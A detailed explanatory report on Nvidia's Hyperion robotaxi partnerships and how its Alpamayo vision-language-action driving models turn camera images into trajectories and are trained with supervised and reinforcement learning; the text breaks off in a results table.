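In its June release, Nvidia described Hyperion as a package that includes its DRIVE AV software, then announced two Hyperion programs that use software from Autobrains. A car described as "built on Hyperion" may therefore run Nvidia's driving software or another company's. Nvidia defines its September list of robotaxi companies even more loosely, including Tesla because Tesla trains its driving models on Nvidia supercomputers.

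Carmakers have a good reason to commit only to the hardware, since they can then change software developers without redesigning the car's computer. Nvidia sells chips either way, and should profit from them well before robotaxi operators make good money on rides, according to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2025). The long list of adopters is strong evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips, but it does little to show that carmakers trust Nvidia's software to drive without a human.

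### What each company has promised

The table below is ordered roughly from the firmest commitment to the loosest. TIER IV is a Japanese developer of self-driving software, VinFast is a Vietnamese carmaker, and HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company.

| Company | What it is building | Driving software | Number or date | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz (CLA) | Car with Level 2 driver assistance | Nvidia | On sale | In production |
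| Lucid (Gravity) | Robotaxi for Uber | Nuro | 20,000 over six years | Purchase commitment |
| Mercedes-Benz (S-Class) | Robotaxi for Uber | Nvidia | None given | Development program |
| Lucid (upcoming US models) | Passenger cars meant for Level 4 | Nvidia | None given | Development program |
| Isuzu and TIER IV | Level 4 buses | Not named; probably TIER IV | None given | Development program |
| Foxconn | Robotaxis in Taiwan | Not named | Service planned for 2028 | Development program |
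| Geely | Robotaxis | Not named | None given | Development program |
| BYD | Level 4 vehicles | Not named | None given | Development program |
| Stellantis, with Foxconn | Robotaxi vans and small cars for Uber | Nvidia in the 2025 agreement; Wayve in a 2026 one | 5,000 to start; production from 2028 | Memorandum |
| Nissan | Robotaxi based on the Leaf, for Uber | Wayve | Tokyo pilot planned for late 2026 | Memorandum |
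| VinFast | Level 4 vehicles for Southeast Asia | Autobrains | None given | Exploring |
| HUMAIN | Robotaxis in Saudi Arabia | Not named | None given | Exploring |

The CLA is the only vehicle in the table that people can already buy with Nvidia's driving software. Leggett (2026) reported in *Nvidia to launch its AI-based autonomous technology in 2026* that Nvidia rates the system "Level 2++", an unofficial industry label for advanced Level 2 assistance.

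The firmest commitment to a specific number of vehicles is for the Lucid Gravity. In July 2025, Uber committed to buying and operating 20,000 of them with partners over six years, Transport Topics reported. That is about 3,300 cars a year, but none would run entirely on Nvidia's software.

Stellantis, which makes Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot cars, did not yet have a firm order when Uber said in October 2025 that the carmaker would be among the first to deliver at least 5,000 Nvidia-powered robotaxis. In its own announcement, Stellantis (2025) called the agreement a "non-binding Memorandum of Understanding", meant as a framework for later contracts, including contracts to buy vehicles.

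Under that memorandum, Stellantis would build robotaxis from its K0 medium-size van and its STLA Small platform, a shared base for small cars. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, would help assemble the hardware, and Nvidia would supply DRIVE AV. Uber would begin operations in the United States, and production would start in 2028. A fleet of 5,000 vehicles spread evenly over 28 cities would put about 180 in each, which is enough for a real service.

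In June 2026, Stellantis signed another non-binding memorandum with Uber, this time with Wayve as the software developer (Vimal, 2026, *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*). Stellantis (2026) said the three companies would "jointly explore" robotaxis on a global scale. The 2025 agreement left each company free to work with others, and nobody appears to have cancelled it. But Nvidia mentioned only the Wayve project in September, so Stellantis robotaxis now look more likely to use Wayve's software than Nvidia's. If so, the 28-city plan has lost the only robotaxi that had both Nvidia's driving software and a published production target.

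The development programs are hard to rank because the companies have published little about them. Nvidia named BYD, the Chinese electric-car maker, first in the headline of its March release but left it out of the September list. That could be an oversight, but it would be surprising if the program were going well. Geely is on the list, with plans to "develop and commercialize robotaxis" alongside unnamed partners. Isuzu and TIER IV were working on "development" of buses in March and were "deploying" them by September, but Nvidia did not say where or how many. Hyundai and Kia, which are not in the table, are developing driving systems on Hyperion but have not named a vehicle.

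Foxconn plans to start its own robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028 on routes between airports and cities, and later to add routes linked to the high-speed rail network. It plans to make Kaohsiung, a port city in the south, one of the first places served. Fixed routes make automated driving easier because engineers can test nearly every junction the cars will meet.

VinFast and HUMAIN have promised the least. A VinFast executive said the company was "exploring" a path to Level 4 with Autobrains and Nvidia. Nvidia did not name a carmaker or a developer of the driving software for HUMAIN's Saudi robotaxis.

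### Bolt, Grab and Lyft

Nvidia also announced in March that three other ride-hailing companies were using Hyperion in their autonomous-vehicle work: Bolt in Europe, Grab in Southeast Asia, and Lyft, Uber's main US rival. It gave no details then, and the September post gave only a few.

Lyft plans to use Hyperion as a reference design for future fleets. It already offers rides in Atlanta in cars from May Mobility, a US developer that runs its own driving software on Nvidia computers. Grab's Hyperion plans depend on WeRide, a Chinese developer that plans to bring its GXR robotaxi, with Hyperion and Thor, to Southeast Asia. Nvidia wrote only that Bolt uses Nvidia technologies to develop and scale autonomous vehicles across Europe.

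None of the three has announced a car that DRIVE AV will drive, so Uber seems to be the only ride-hailing company so far that has signed up for Nvidia's Level 4 driving software.

### Chinese carmakers and the US market

US rules effectively keep BYD and Geely out of the two launch areas. On January 14, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale of connected vehicles with ties to China or Russia. Practically every new car is a connected vehicle, meaning that it communicates with outside networks. The bureau worries that either government could force a company to share data from the cars or give it remote access to them. The rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which includes cars and most vans but not full-size buses.

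From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction may not sell new connected vehicles in the United States. Carmakers usually start selling a model year's cars during the previous calendar year, so the ban already affects new cars. It applies "even if the vehicle was made in the United States", according to BIS. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the rule also bars these carmakers from offering commercial services with self-driving vehicles, so they can't run their own robotaxi services there.

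From model year 2027, the rule also bars other carmakers from selling cars in the United States with connectivity or self-driving software from companies that have close enough ties to China, according to BIS. Mercedes-Benz could sell Uber an S-Class with Nvidia's software, but almost certainly not one with software from Momenta, its Chinese partner. A ban on importing Chinese connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030.

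A company can ask for permission to make a sale the rule would otherwise forbid, according to BIS. BYD or Geely could ask, but a self-driving car with many cameras and a connection to a remote operations center is close to the worst case the bureau had in mind.

The US rule does not stop Uber from using Chinese cars in the plan's European, Australian or Asian cities. Those cars would still have to run DRIVE AV, and neither BYD nor Geely has said that its Level 4 vehicles will run it.

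### Which car could start in Los Angeles and San Francisco

The first cars must be carrying passengers by June 30, 2027. Stellantis does not plan to start production until 2028, although Transport Topics reported that pilot programs would begin in the United States before then. Foxconn's service is due in Taiwan in 2028. Nissan and VinFast are using other companies' driving software and are focused on Asia.

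The Lucid Gravity is already driving itself around Silicon Valley, so it would be ideal if it had the right software. Lucid plans to use Nvidia's full driving software in upcoming US models, according to The Robot Report, but it described those as passenger vehicles, with no connection to the Uber plan.

In its January statement on the S-Class robotaxi, Mercedes-Benz said the car has backups for steering, braking, computing and power. Nvidia's Hyperion 10 specification does not include the backup brakes and steering. Soares wrote that the platform is mainly for premium robotaxis and chauffeur services. A luxury sedan would suit a small launch in Los Angeles, but building enough of them for 28 cities would be expensive.

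The main reason for doubt is timing. In the same statement, Mercedes-Benz said that test cars for its Momenta project would be on the road in Abu Dhabi during 2026 and that Lumo would operate the service. It gave no such details for the Nvidia version.

When Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership on October 16, 2026, they listed automated luxury-car services as an objective but still gave no launch date and no sign of regulatory approval (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). They also named no models and described their aim as automated driving "in the next decade" (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). That is an odd timeframe for a car due in Los Angeles in less than nine months. But the extension may have been about later models, so it is only mild evidence against the S-Class arriving on schedule.

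Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system in Europe earlier in 2026 because of high development costs, partly due to an expensive lidar, according to Anderson (2026) in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*. Anderson expects the company to go straight to Level 4. A robotaxi S-Class would also need expensive hardware, though a car that earns fares all day can justify more of it than a private car can.

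Uber and Nvidia may not need a production robotaxi to meet the first date, because the operator can brake and steer if something fails. A few dozen S-Classes with added computers and sensors would be enough. The companies could perhaps even use modified CLAs until they are ready to remove the operator.

The companies seem most likely to meet the date with converted S-Classes that have operators. They could still use an unexpected car from another carmaker, since the subtitle of Uber and Nvidia's joint release refers to "leading OEMs", meaning more than one carmaker. But with less than seven months left, that carmaker would need to have been working on the project privately for some time.

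The choice of car becomes more urgent in 2028, when the companies need enough vehicles for all 28 cities. Even if Stellantis returned to Nvidia's software, its vans might arrive too late to help much. If operators stay for six months, the vans would have to be carrying passengers by the end of June 2028, but Stellantis has said only that production should start that year.

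## How Alpamayo turns camera images into a path

The robotaxis' software will have to choose a path through traffic about ten times a second. Nvidia has published little about how DRIVE AV does this, but it has described in detail Alpamayo, the family of models the cars are to use. The fullest account is *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers about a model the company has since renamed Alpamayo 1.

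Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text and actions. A large network, the backbone, processes the camera images and generates a short reasoning trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The car would follow only the start of each trajectory, because a new one soon replaces it.

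### From images to tokens

The backbone is a language model that also accepts images. Language models work on tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. For an image, each token is a list of numbers that describes one small patch of the picture.

Alpamayo 1 first divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 448 by 280 pixels gives 32 × 20 = 640 patches. The model then halves the grid in both directions, which leaves 16 × 10 = 160 tokens.

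Images of this size are coarse. A pedestrian 50 meters away would be only about 7 pixels tall in the image from a camera with a 120-degree view, but about 29 pixels tall with a 30-degree view. Alpamayo 1 uses one camera of each kind at the front, plus one on each side.

The released model takes in the four latest images from each camera, the car's position and heading at 16 moments over the past 1.6 seconds, and a text prompt to produce reasoning and then a trajectory. At 160 tokens each, the 16 images would make 2,560 tokens. These details come from *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a study of the released code by Jeon, Lee and colleagues at two South Korean universities.

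The four images from each camera span less than half a second. If a child ran behind a parked van a second ago, the child is in none of the 16 images. A human driver would remember the child. A robotaxi needs some way to do the same, such as using older images or other software that tracks people it has already detected.

The number of tokens also grows with the number of cameras. Four images from each of the 14 exterior cameras on a Hyperion 10 car would make 8,960 tokens, which would slow the model down. Cao and colleagues tested ways to use fewer tokens. One method combines the images from all the cameras at a given moment into a single three-dimensional summary, which can take as few as 288 tokens however many cameras there are. Another, called Flex, compresses images from several cameras and moments together. In a test with four cameras, it used as few as eight tokens per image with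 no loss of accuracy. Adding cameras therefore need not slow the model much, although the paper's other experiments used the simpler method, which takes 160 tokens per image.

### Writing the reasoning trace

The backbone in the paper is Cosmos-Reason, a model that Nvidia developed for robots and vehicles. It processes all the input tokens together and stores the intermediate results in a cache. It then writes the reasoning trace one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the earlier ones.

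The trace consists of a driving decision and its causes, a format Nvidia calls Chain of Causation. At a construction site, for example, the model wrote that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". Jeon and colleagues found that the released model's traces are 11 to 20 tokens long, about one short sentence.

The action expert uses the whole cache, which covers the images and the car's recent motion as well as the reasoning trace. It can therefore respond to a pedestrian whom the trace leaves out, but the architecture does not force the trajectory to follow the stated reasoning.

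The reasoning takes up very little of the cache. Jeon and colleagues measured a cache of about 454 megabytes, and the 64 steps of the trajectory added 9.44 megabytes. If each step takes as much space as one token, the cache holds about 3,080 tokens, of which at most 20 are reasoning. Those tokens could still have a large influence, because the backbone generates them after processing everything else.

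### From random noise to a plan

The action expert starts with a random acceleration and curvature for each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart. It adjusts these values over several rounds until they form a sensible plan. This method, called flow matching, is closely related to the diffusion methods behind many AI image generators.

Starting from noise helps because a scene often has more than one good plan. A driver behind a cyclist could wait or pass. A network that learned to predict the average of the two might steer partway out and hit the cyclist. With flow matching, one random start can lead to waiting and another to passing.

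In training, the network learns from recorded drives. Call the recorded accelerations and curvatures *u* and a set of random numbers *ε*. The training program mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

z(t) = t·u + (1 − t)·ε

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded plan. The direction from the noise to the plan is *u* − *ε*. The action expert, *v*, has to predict that direction from the mixture, the value of *t* and the cache, *c*. The training program adjusts the network to reduce its average error, the flow-matching loss:

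L = E ‖v(z(t), t, c) − (u − ε)‖

Here ‖…‖ is the size of the error and E is the average over many drives, random draws and values of *t*.

On the road there is no recorded plan to compare with. The action expert starts from noise, z(0), and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts:

z(t + δ) = z(t) + δ·v(z(t), t, c)

The default step size, *δ*, is 0.1, so the model turns noise into a finished plan in ten steps. Cao and colleagues also used five steps of 0.2 to save time, with negligible loss of quality.

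For example, if the right acceleration at one point in the plan is −1.0 and the random starting value is 0.6, the correct direction is −1.0 − 0.6 = −1.6. Each step of 0.1 changes the value by −0.16, so it reaches −1.0 after ten steps. In practice, the network's predictions change a little from step to step, so the route from the starting value to the final one is not perfectly straight.

The backbone could instead generate the trajectory as tokens, as it does the reasoning. In the paper's timing test, generating 127 trajectory tokens took 222 milliseconds, while flow matching took 8.75 milliseconds. Flow matching also gave smoother driving, with 97 percent of trajectories within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44 percent for a model of the same size that generated each trajectory as six compressed tokens.

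Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese news report on a newer Alpamayo model, points out a weakness in this design. Training the action expert does not change the backbone, so if the backbone misreads a scene, training the action expert on good trajectories cannot correct the misreading.

### Why the model predicts acceleration and curvature

A trajectory is a series of positions and headings. Cao and colleagues first tried to predict the positions directly, but they found that noise in the recorded positions often made training work less well.

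Small errors in a car's recorded positions cause large errors in the acceleration calculated from them. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed and its position is recorded every tenth of a second, but one position is 5 centimeters too far forward. The car then appears to go 0.5 meters per second too fast just before that point and 0.5 too slow just after it. That looks like braking at 10 meters per second squared, as hard as an emergency stop. The researchers therefore train the model on a smoothed series of accelerations and curvatures computed from each recording.

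Curvature measures how tightly a path bends. It is 1 divided by the radius of the turn, so a turn with a 50-meter radius has a curvature of 0.02 per meter. The software converts the predictions back into positions with the equations for a unicycle, an idealized vehicle that always moves in the direction it points:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + Δt·aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + Δt·κᵢ·vᵢ + ½·Δt²·κᵢ·aᵢ

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ½·Δt·(vᵢ·cos θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁·cos θᵢ₊₁)

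yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ + ½·Δt·(vᵢ·sin θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁·sin θᵢ₊₁)

In these equations, *v* is now the car's speed, *θ* its heading in radians, *x* and *y* its position, *a* the acceleration and *κ* the curvature. Δt is 0.1 seconds.

Suppose a car at x = 0, y = 0 is heading along the *x* axis at 10 meters per second (36 km/h). The model predicts gentle braking (*a* = −2) and a gentle turn (*κ* = 0.02).

- The new speed is 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 9.8 meters per second.
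- The new heading is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.005 × 0.02 × (−2) = 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.
- The new *x* is 0.05 × (10 + 9.8 × cos 0.0198) = 0.99 meters.
- The new *y* is 0.05 × (0 + 9.8 × sin 0.0198) = 0.0097 meters, or about 1 centimeter.

The software repeats this 64 times, starting each step where the last one ended. The resulting trajectory can't jump sideways or turn on the spot, which a list of freely chosen positions could do.

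The equations allow some physically impossible motions. A curvature of 0.2 at 10 meters per second would require a sideways acceleration of 20 meters per second squared, about twice gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tires. The model has to learn from its training data to avoid such values. The unicycle equations also fail in a skid, when a car no longer moves in the direction it points.

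### How long one cycle takes

Cao and colleagues timed each stage of a planning cycle on an RTX 6000 Pro, a powerful Nvidia graphics card for workstations.

| Stage | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.43 ms | 3% |
| Processing all the input | 16.54 ms | 17% |
| Writing 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 ms | 71% |
| Producing the trajectory in five steps | 8.75 ms | 9% |
| Total | 98.72 ms | 100% |

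The total is just under the 100 milliseconds that the researchers give as a typical limit for real-time driving. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 meters in that time. Without the reasoning, the cycle would take 29 milliseconds and the car would travel 0.4 meters. The extra meter is a fairly small drawback if the reasoning leads to better decisions, since an alert human takes much longer than a tenth of a second to react. These figures exclude the time the brakes need to respond.

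However, the test shows little about how fast Alpamayo would run in a production car, which would use a Thor chip instead of a workstation card. The card's memory can deliver about 1.8 terabytes per second, more than six times as much as Thor's. If memory speed is the bottleneck on both, 40 tokens of reasoning would take nearly half a second on Thor, and the car would travel more than 6 meters in that time.

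The timed model was probably also smaller than the one Nvidia released. Each token took 1.75 milliseconds, long enough for the card to read about 3 gigabytes from memory. The released model's backbone has eight billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes even at four bits. The researchers don't give the size of the timed model, but they ran many other experiments on a version with half a billion parameters.

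They also used the model to drive a test vehicle through city streets and report that it handled complex situations without human intervention. They don't give the distance, number of trips or hours driven, so the test is evidence that the model can drive a real car, but not of how reliably.

Jeon and colleagues ran the released ten-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, and it was much slower, taking about four seconds to produce one trajectory. A car at 50 km/h would travel 55 meters in that time. Writing the reasoning took one to two seconds, at about ten tokens per second, and the action expert took about 0.65 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to processing the images and other input.

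The DGX Spark is a reasonable stand-in for Thor when the model is generating text, because the two have the same rated memory speed. But the researchers started from Nvidia's research code, which is not optimized for a car. The four-second time therefore suggests that the released model needs a lot of work before it could drive, more than it suggests that Thor is too slow for this kind of model.

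Jeon and colleagues also greatly reduced the time the model takes to produce several trajectories for the same scene. Alpamayo 1 writes a separate reasoning trace for each trajectory, and six trajectories took 13.33 seconds. The researchers cut this to 4.10 seconds by making all six share one trace and removing some unnecessary memory copying, with little change in the trajectories' accuracy or variety. The random starting numbers seem to provide enough variety by themselves. A car that needs only one trajectory would gain much less, since the researchers cut the action expert's time by only about 0.2 seconds in that case.

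They suggest that a slow reasoning model could still be useful as a safety check on a small, fast model that steers from moment to moment. This could work for a construction site visible from 200 meters away, but not for a child who runs into the road.

### The published versions

Nvidia has released four main versions of Alpamayo since January 2026.

| Version | Parameters | Cameras | Main additions |
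|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 4 | First open version |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 4 by default; can vary | Text and navigation instructions; answers to questions |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | Up to 7 | View in all directions; named maneuvers; automatic labeling |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2.65 billion | 6 | Runs on Thor; can skip the reasoning trace |

A taxi needs the navigation instructions in version 1.5. At a junction, a car could safely turn left or continue straight, and the camera images don't show where the passenger wants to go.

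Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest version, has a 32-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert with about two billion parameters. It can also name the maneuver it plans, such as yielding or changing lanes, and draw boxes around the objects it mentions. Both features help engineers check its output, and other driving software could use the named maneuver as an input.

Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super on May 31 and released its weights, or trained parameters, on August 4. The license lets companies modify the model, use it commercially and sell what they make from it. Nvidia has since extended this license to Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which it had first released for research and development. Outsiders can run and retrain the models, but they can't reproduce them from scratch because the full set of training data remains private.

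### Why 2 Super needs a smaller copy

Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet written for AI systems, gives 2 Super's peak memory use as 72,115 mebibytes, or about 76 gigabytes. Nvidia lists 64 gigabytes of memory for Thor. Engineers could make the model fit by storing its parameters less precisely, but it would still be too slow. At one byte per parameter, Thor could read the 32-billion-parameter backbone only about eight times a second. A 15-token trace would take almost two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 meters.

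Nvidia uses distillation, training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The teacher processes recorded drives in a data center, so it can take several seconds per scene. According to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the student can learn from the teacher's outputs, such as its trajectories and reasoning traces, or from its internal representations of a scene. Engineers then reduce the precision of the student's parameters and optimize the model for Thor.

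A student model can learn more from a good teacher model than from recordings alone, because the teacher can generate explanations for drives recorded without them. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, and it may be too small to retain everything the teacher learned about rare situations. Handling those situations is the main reason to use a reasoning model, so a good result for 2 Super does not guarantee a good result for its student.

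Alpamayo 2 Edge is Nvidia's example of such a student model. Nvidia released it on November 10, 2026, and described its purpose in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). According to Leiphone, the model takes in 22 images from six cameras, and the oldest front images are two seconds old. Its input could therefore still show a child who disappeared behind a van one second ago.

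Edge can also save time on reasoning. In routine driving it writes a single marker and goes straight to the trajectory, and it writes a full reasoning trace only when the traffic is complicated. At Thor's memory speed, a full trace of 11 to 20 tokens could take a whole tenth-of-a-second cycle or more, leaving no time to process the images and generate the trajectory. Nvidia also uses speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little computation and checks them together.

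This approach has two drawbacks. Edge is likely to be slowest in complicated traffic, where a fast reaction may matter most. Leiphone also reports that Nvidia has not described any separate system for detecting difficult scenes, so the model has to learn when to reason. If it misclassifies a dangerous scene as routine, it will skip the reasoning that scene requires.

### How Alpamayo relates to DRIVE AV

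Alpamayo models are open, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and test one, as Jeon and colleagues did. DRIVE AV is proprietary and available to carmakers that work with Nvidia, but there appears to be no public version for independent researchers.

Nvidia has disclosed only an outline of how Alpamayo and DRIVE AV fit together. At the launch in January, it described Alpamayo models as teachers that developers can distill into the backbones of their own driving systems, "rather than running directly in-vehicle", as quoted in Highways News' *NVIDIA launches Alpamayo family of open-source AI models*. In its August fact sheet, Nvidia says that calling Alpamayo its self-driving system is a common mistake, but its joint release with Uber names Alpamayo as part of the 28-city plan. DRIVE AV in the Uber cars will therefore probably contain a distilled Alpamayo model alongside other software.

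The research paper's acknowledgments offer some support for this reading. The researchers thank Xinzhou Wu and Ali Kani, who run Nvidia's automotive work, for their leadership, and credit a colleague who led development "on the production side" with key input on the data and architecture. The research and production teams evidently work closely together, although this doesn't show that they use the same model.

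Nvidia does not appear to have said which Alpamayo version the Uber cars will use, how large the distilled model will be, or whether it will write a reasoning trace while driving. Edge is the obvious candidate because it already runs on Thor, but Nvidia could have a private model with more training data or more sensors. Nvidia also hasn't explained how DRIVE AV combines the model's trajectory with radar and lidar data.

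The driving model in the Uber cars could do worse than Alpamayo 2 Super because it has to be much smaller. The open models are good evidence that Nvidia can build this kind of system, but only tests of DRIVE AV itself can give a reliable estimate of how often the cars will make mistakes.

There may be little time for such tests in production cars. In its August fact sheet, Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, months before the Los Angeles launch is due.

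## How Alpamayo is trained, and what the training gains

Any Alpamayo model in an Uber car will probably have learned much of its driving from a larger model, so the larger model's training affects how the car drives. That training has three stages. The model first learns to predict how human drivers steer, brake and accelerate. It then learns to imitate written explanations of their decisions. Finally, it makes many attempts and learns most from those that score best. Nvidia's researchers described this process for Alpamayo 1 and measured the effects of several parts. The later models seem to use much the same process with more data.

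### The driving data

The researchers used 80,000 hours of recorded driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. The recordings include video from seven cameras and data on the car's motion, and they cover highways, city streets and varied weather. For testing, the researchers set aside recordings from separate areas, so a model could not score well just by remembering a junction.

A recording shows what a driver did but not why, so the researchers built the Chain of Causation dataset, 700,000 clips labeled with a driving decision and its causes. AI models wrote most of the labels, and the researchers thought people had to verify about 10 percent.

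Nvidia has since used more recordings and more labels. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the technical summary for version 1.5, reports 3 million reasoning traces from the same 80,000 hours. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports about 115,000 hours and 3.7 million traces for the largest model. By August, Nvidia had released only 2,077 human-verified labels, fewer than one for every thousand traces used to train 2 Super.

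Uber's planned contribution of three million hours would be 26 times the driving used to train 2 Super, but more hours may not help much by themselves. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on different numbers of clips for the same number of training steps. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the error in its planned paths by 13 percent, but going from 500,000 to 2 million reduced it by less than 1 percent more. A larger model with more training could probably learn more from the extra clips. The error is also an average over mostly routine driving, so it could hide improvements in rare situations, where Uber's recordings seem most likely to be useful.

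### How a label is made

Earlier datasets of driving explanations often had vague labels, such as advice to be cautious, or described the weather and scenery without connecting them to a decision. Some gave causes that appeared only after the driver had reacted. Nvidia's researchers call this last error causal confusion and designed their labeling process largely to prevent it.

Suppose a driver begins to brake ten seconds into a clip. The keyframe, the moment the label describes, is about half a second earlier, at 9.5 seconds. The annotator first watches only the two seconds before the keyframe, from 7.5 to 9.5, and notes anything that could affect the driver's decision, such as a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a short explanation using only the causes already noted.

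Without this separation, an annotator could easily get the cause wrong. Suppose the driver brakes for a yellow light and a child steps into the road two seconds later. An annotator who has watched the whole clip might write that the driver braked for the child. But the model receives images only up to the keyframe, before the child appears. Training on that label would teach the model to mention children who aren't in its images and to overlook the yellow light.

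When a car stops for a traffic light, the keyframe can't come before the light turns yellow or red, because until then there is no visible reason to stop. For situations that develop slowly, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, annotators mark a range of time instead of one moment.

Annotators choose the decision from a fixed list of 15, seven for speed and eight for steering, and can pick at most one of each. The list includes "yield" and "stop for static constraints" as separate choices. The list of causes is open-ended, but annotators should give the most immediate one. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should name the other car as the cause. Annotators also discard clips in which the recorded driver did something illegal or unsafe. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 percent of them again.

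For the automatic labels, software picks out moments when the car's motion changes, such as from steady speed to braking. A large AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 then receives the video at two images per second, along with data on the car's motion, and writes the explanation. Its instructions limit it to causes in the two seconds before the keyframe.

The researchers tested the automatic labels on 2,000 samples by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about each one. Its answers matched human judgments 92 percent of the time. Labels in the structured format scored 132.8 percent higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations did. That is a low baseline, because if the maximum score is 100 percent, the free-form explanations can't have scored above 43 percent. GPT-5 was also one of the labelers, so as the grader it could have missed its own mistakes.

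Even a careful label gives only a plausible cause, because nobody asked the drivers why they braked. This matters little for training a model to respond to the right things, but it matters more to an investigator who wants to treat the model's explanation as the real reason for a crash.

### Learning actions, then explanations

The backbone starts with general training on physical scenes, including 100,000 extra driving samples. In the first stage, the researchers turn each recorded path into 128 action tokens, two for each of its 64 steps, and train the backbone to predict each token from the ones before it, as a language model learns to predict words. The action expert learns through flow matching to produce the same paths.

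On the road, the model uses only the action expert's path, but the tokens are useful in training because they put reasoning and actions in one sequence. The backbone can then learn that "slow down for the cyclist" usually comes before tokens for braking.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples with known answers. The model sees a labeled clip and learns to make the recorded explanation and action more probable. With *o* for the images and recent motion, *r* for the explanation, *a* for the action and *π* for the probability the model assigns, the training program minimizes this loss:

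L = −E[log π(r, a | o)]

The loss is zero if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The loss rewards close imitation of the labels, so the model also learns their mistakes. It can mention obstacles that aren't there, or state one decision and plan another. In an example from the researchers, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the path it planned, the car stopped halfway and never started again.

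### Learning from rewards

The third stage, reinforcement learning, is meant to fix such problems. The model makes several attempts at the same scene, each with an explanation and a path, and a program scores each attempt with three kinds of reward.

A separate AI model scores reasoning quality from 0 to 5 by comparing the explanation with the one in the dataset. A 5 means both the decision and its causes match, and a 0 means the explanation is unrelated to the right one or the opposite of it.

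To check whether the model's reasoning agrees with its action, software converts the planned path into simple maneuvers, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the explanation. The attempt scores 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the software can't interpret the explanation.

The last reward is for the quality of the path:

r_path = λ₁·‖x − x_human‖² + λ₂·(1 if the path hits something, otherwise 0) + λ₃·J

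Here *x* is the planned path, *x*_human is the path the human driver took, and *J* is the jerk, or how quickly the acceleration changes. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. Since all three terms measure something undesirable, the weights have to be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

The researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same scene. An attempt's relative advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.

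Suppose the model makes four attempts at a construction site. To keep the numbers simple, this invented example divides the reasoning score by 5 and adds the three rewards with equal weight.

| Explanation | Planned path | Reasoning | Agreement | Path | Total | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right to avoid the barriers | Moves right | 1.0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | +1.0 |
| Slow down for the barriers | Slows down | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
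| Keep following the car ahead | Hits a barrier | 0.2 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Move right to avoid the barriers | Hits a barrier | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The average total is 0.8. The training program converts each relative advantage *A* into a weight:

wᵢ = exp(β·Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·Aⱼ)

The number *β* controls how strongly the program favors the best attempts. With *β* = 2, the weights are 73, 22, 3 and 2 percent, in the same order as the table. The program then adjusts the model to make the heavily weighted attempts more probable. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from its second-stage version, which makes it harder for the model to exploit flaws in the rewards.

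If all four attempts were equally good, every relative advantage would be zero and the weights would be equal, so the model learns little from an easy scene. Each update also takes a lot of compute, so the researchers pick scenes where the model's preferences among its attempts differ most from the rewards, then mix in a similar number of random scenes.

The third attempt in the table hits a barrier but still gets the full score for agreement, because the car does exactly what the explanation describes. The agreement reward is therefore useful only alongside the other rewards.

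Nvidia has since released AlpaGym, a system for reinforcement learning in a simulator. Nvidia says each braking or steering choice in the simulator affects what the model sees next, so the model can learn from mistakes that build up over time. As of August, AlpaGym supported only Alpamayo 1.5.

### What each reward changed

The researchers tested the rewards on a model with half a billion parameters, adding them one at a time. For each scene, they took the most likely of the model's six attempts. The path error below is the average distance in meters between the planned path and the human driver's path. A close encounter means the planned path came too near another road user.

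| Training | Path error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
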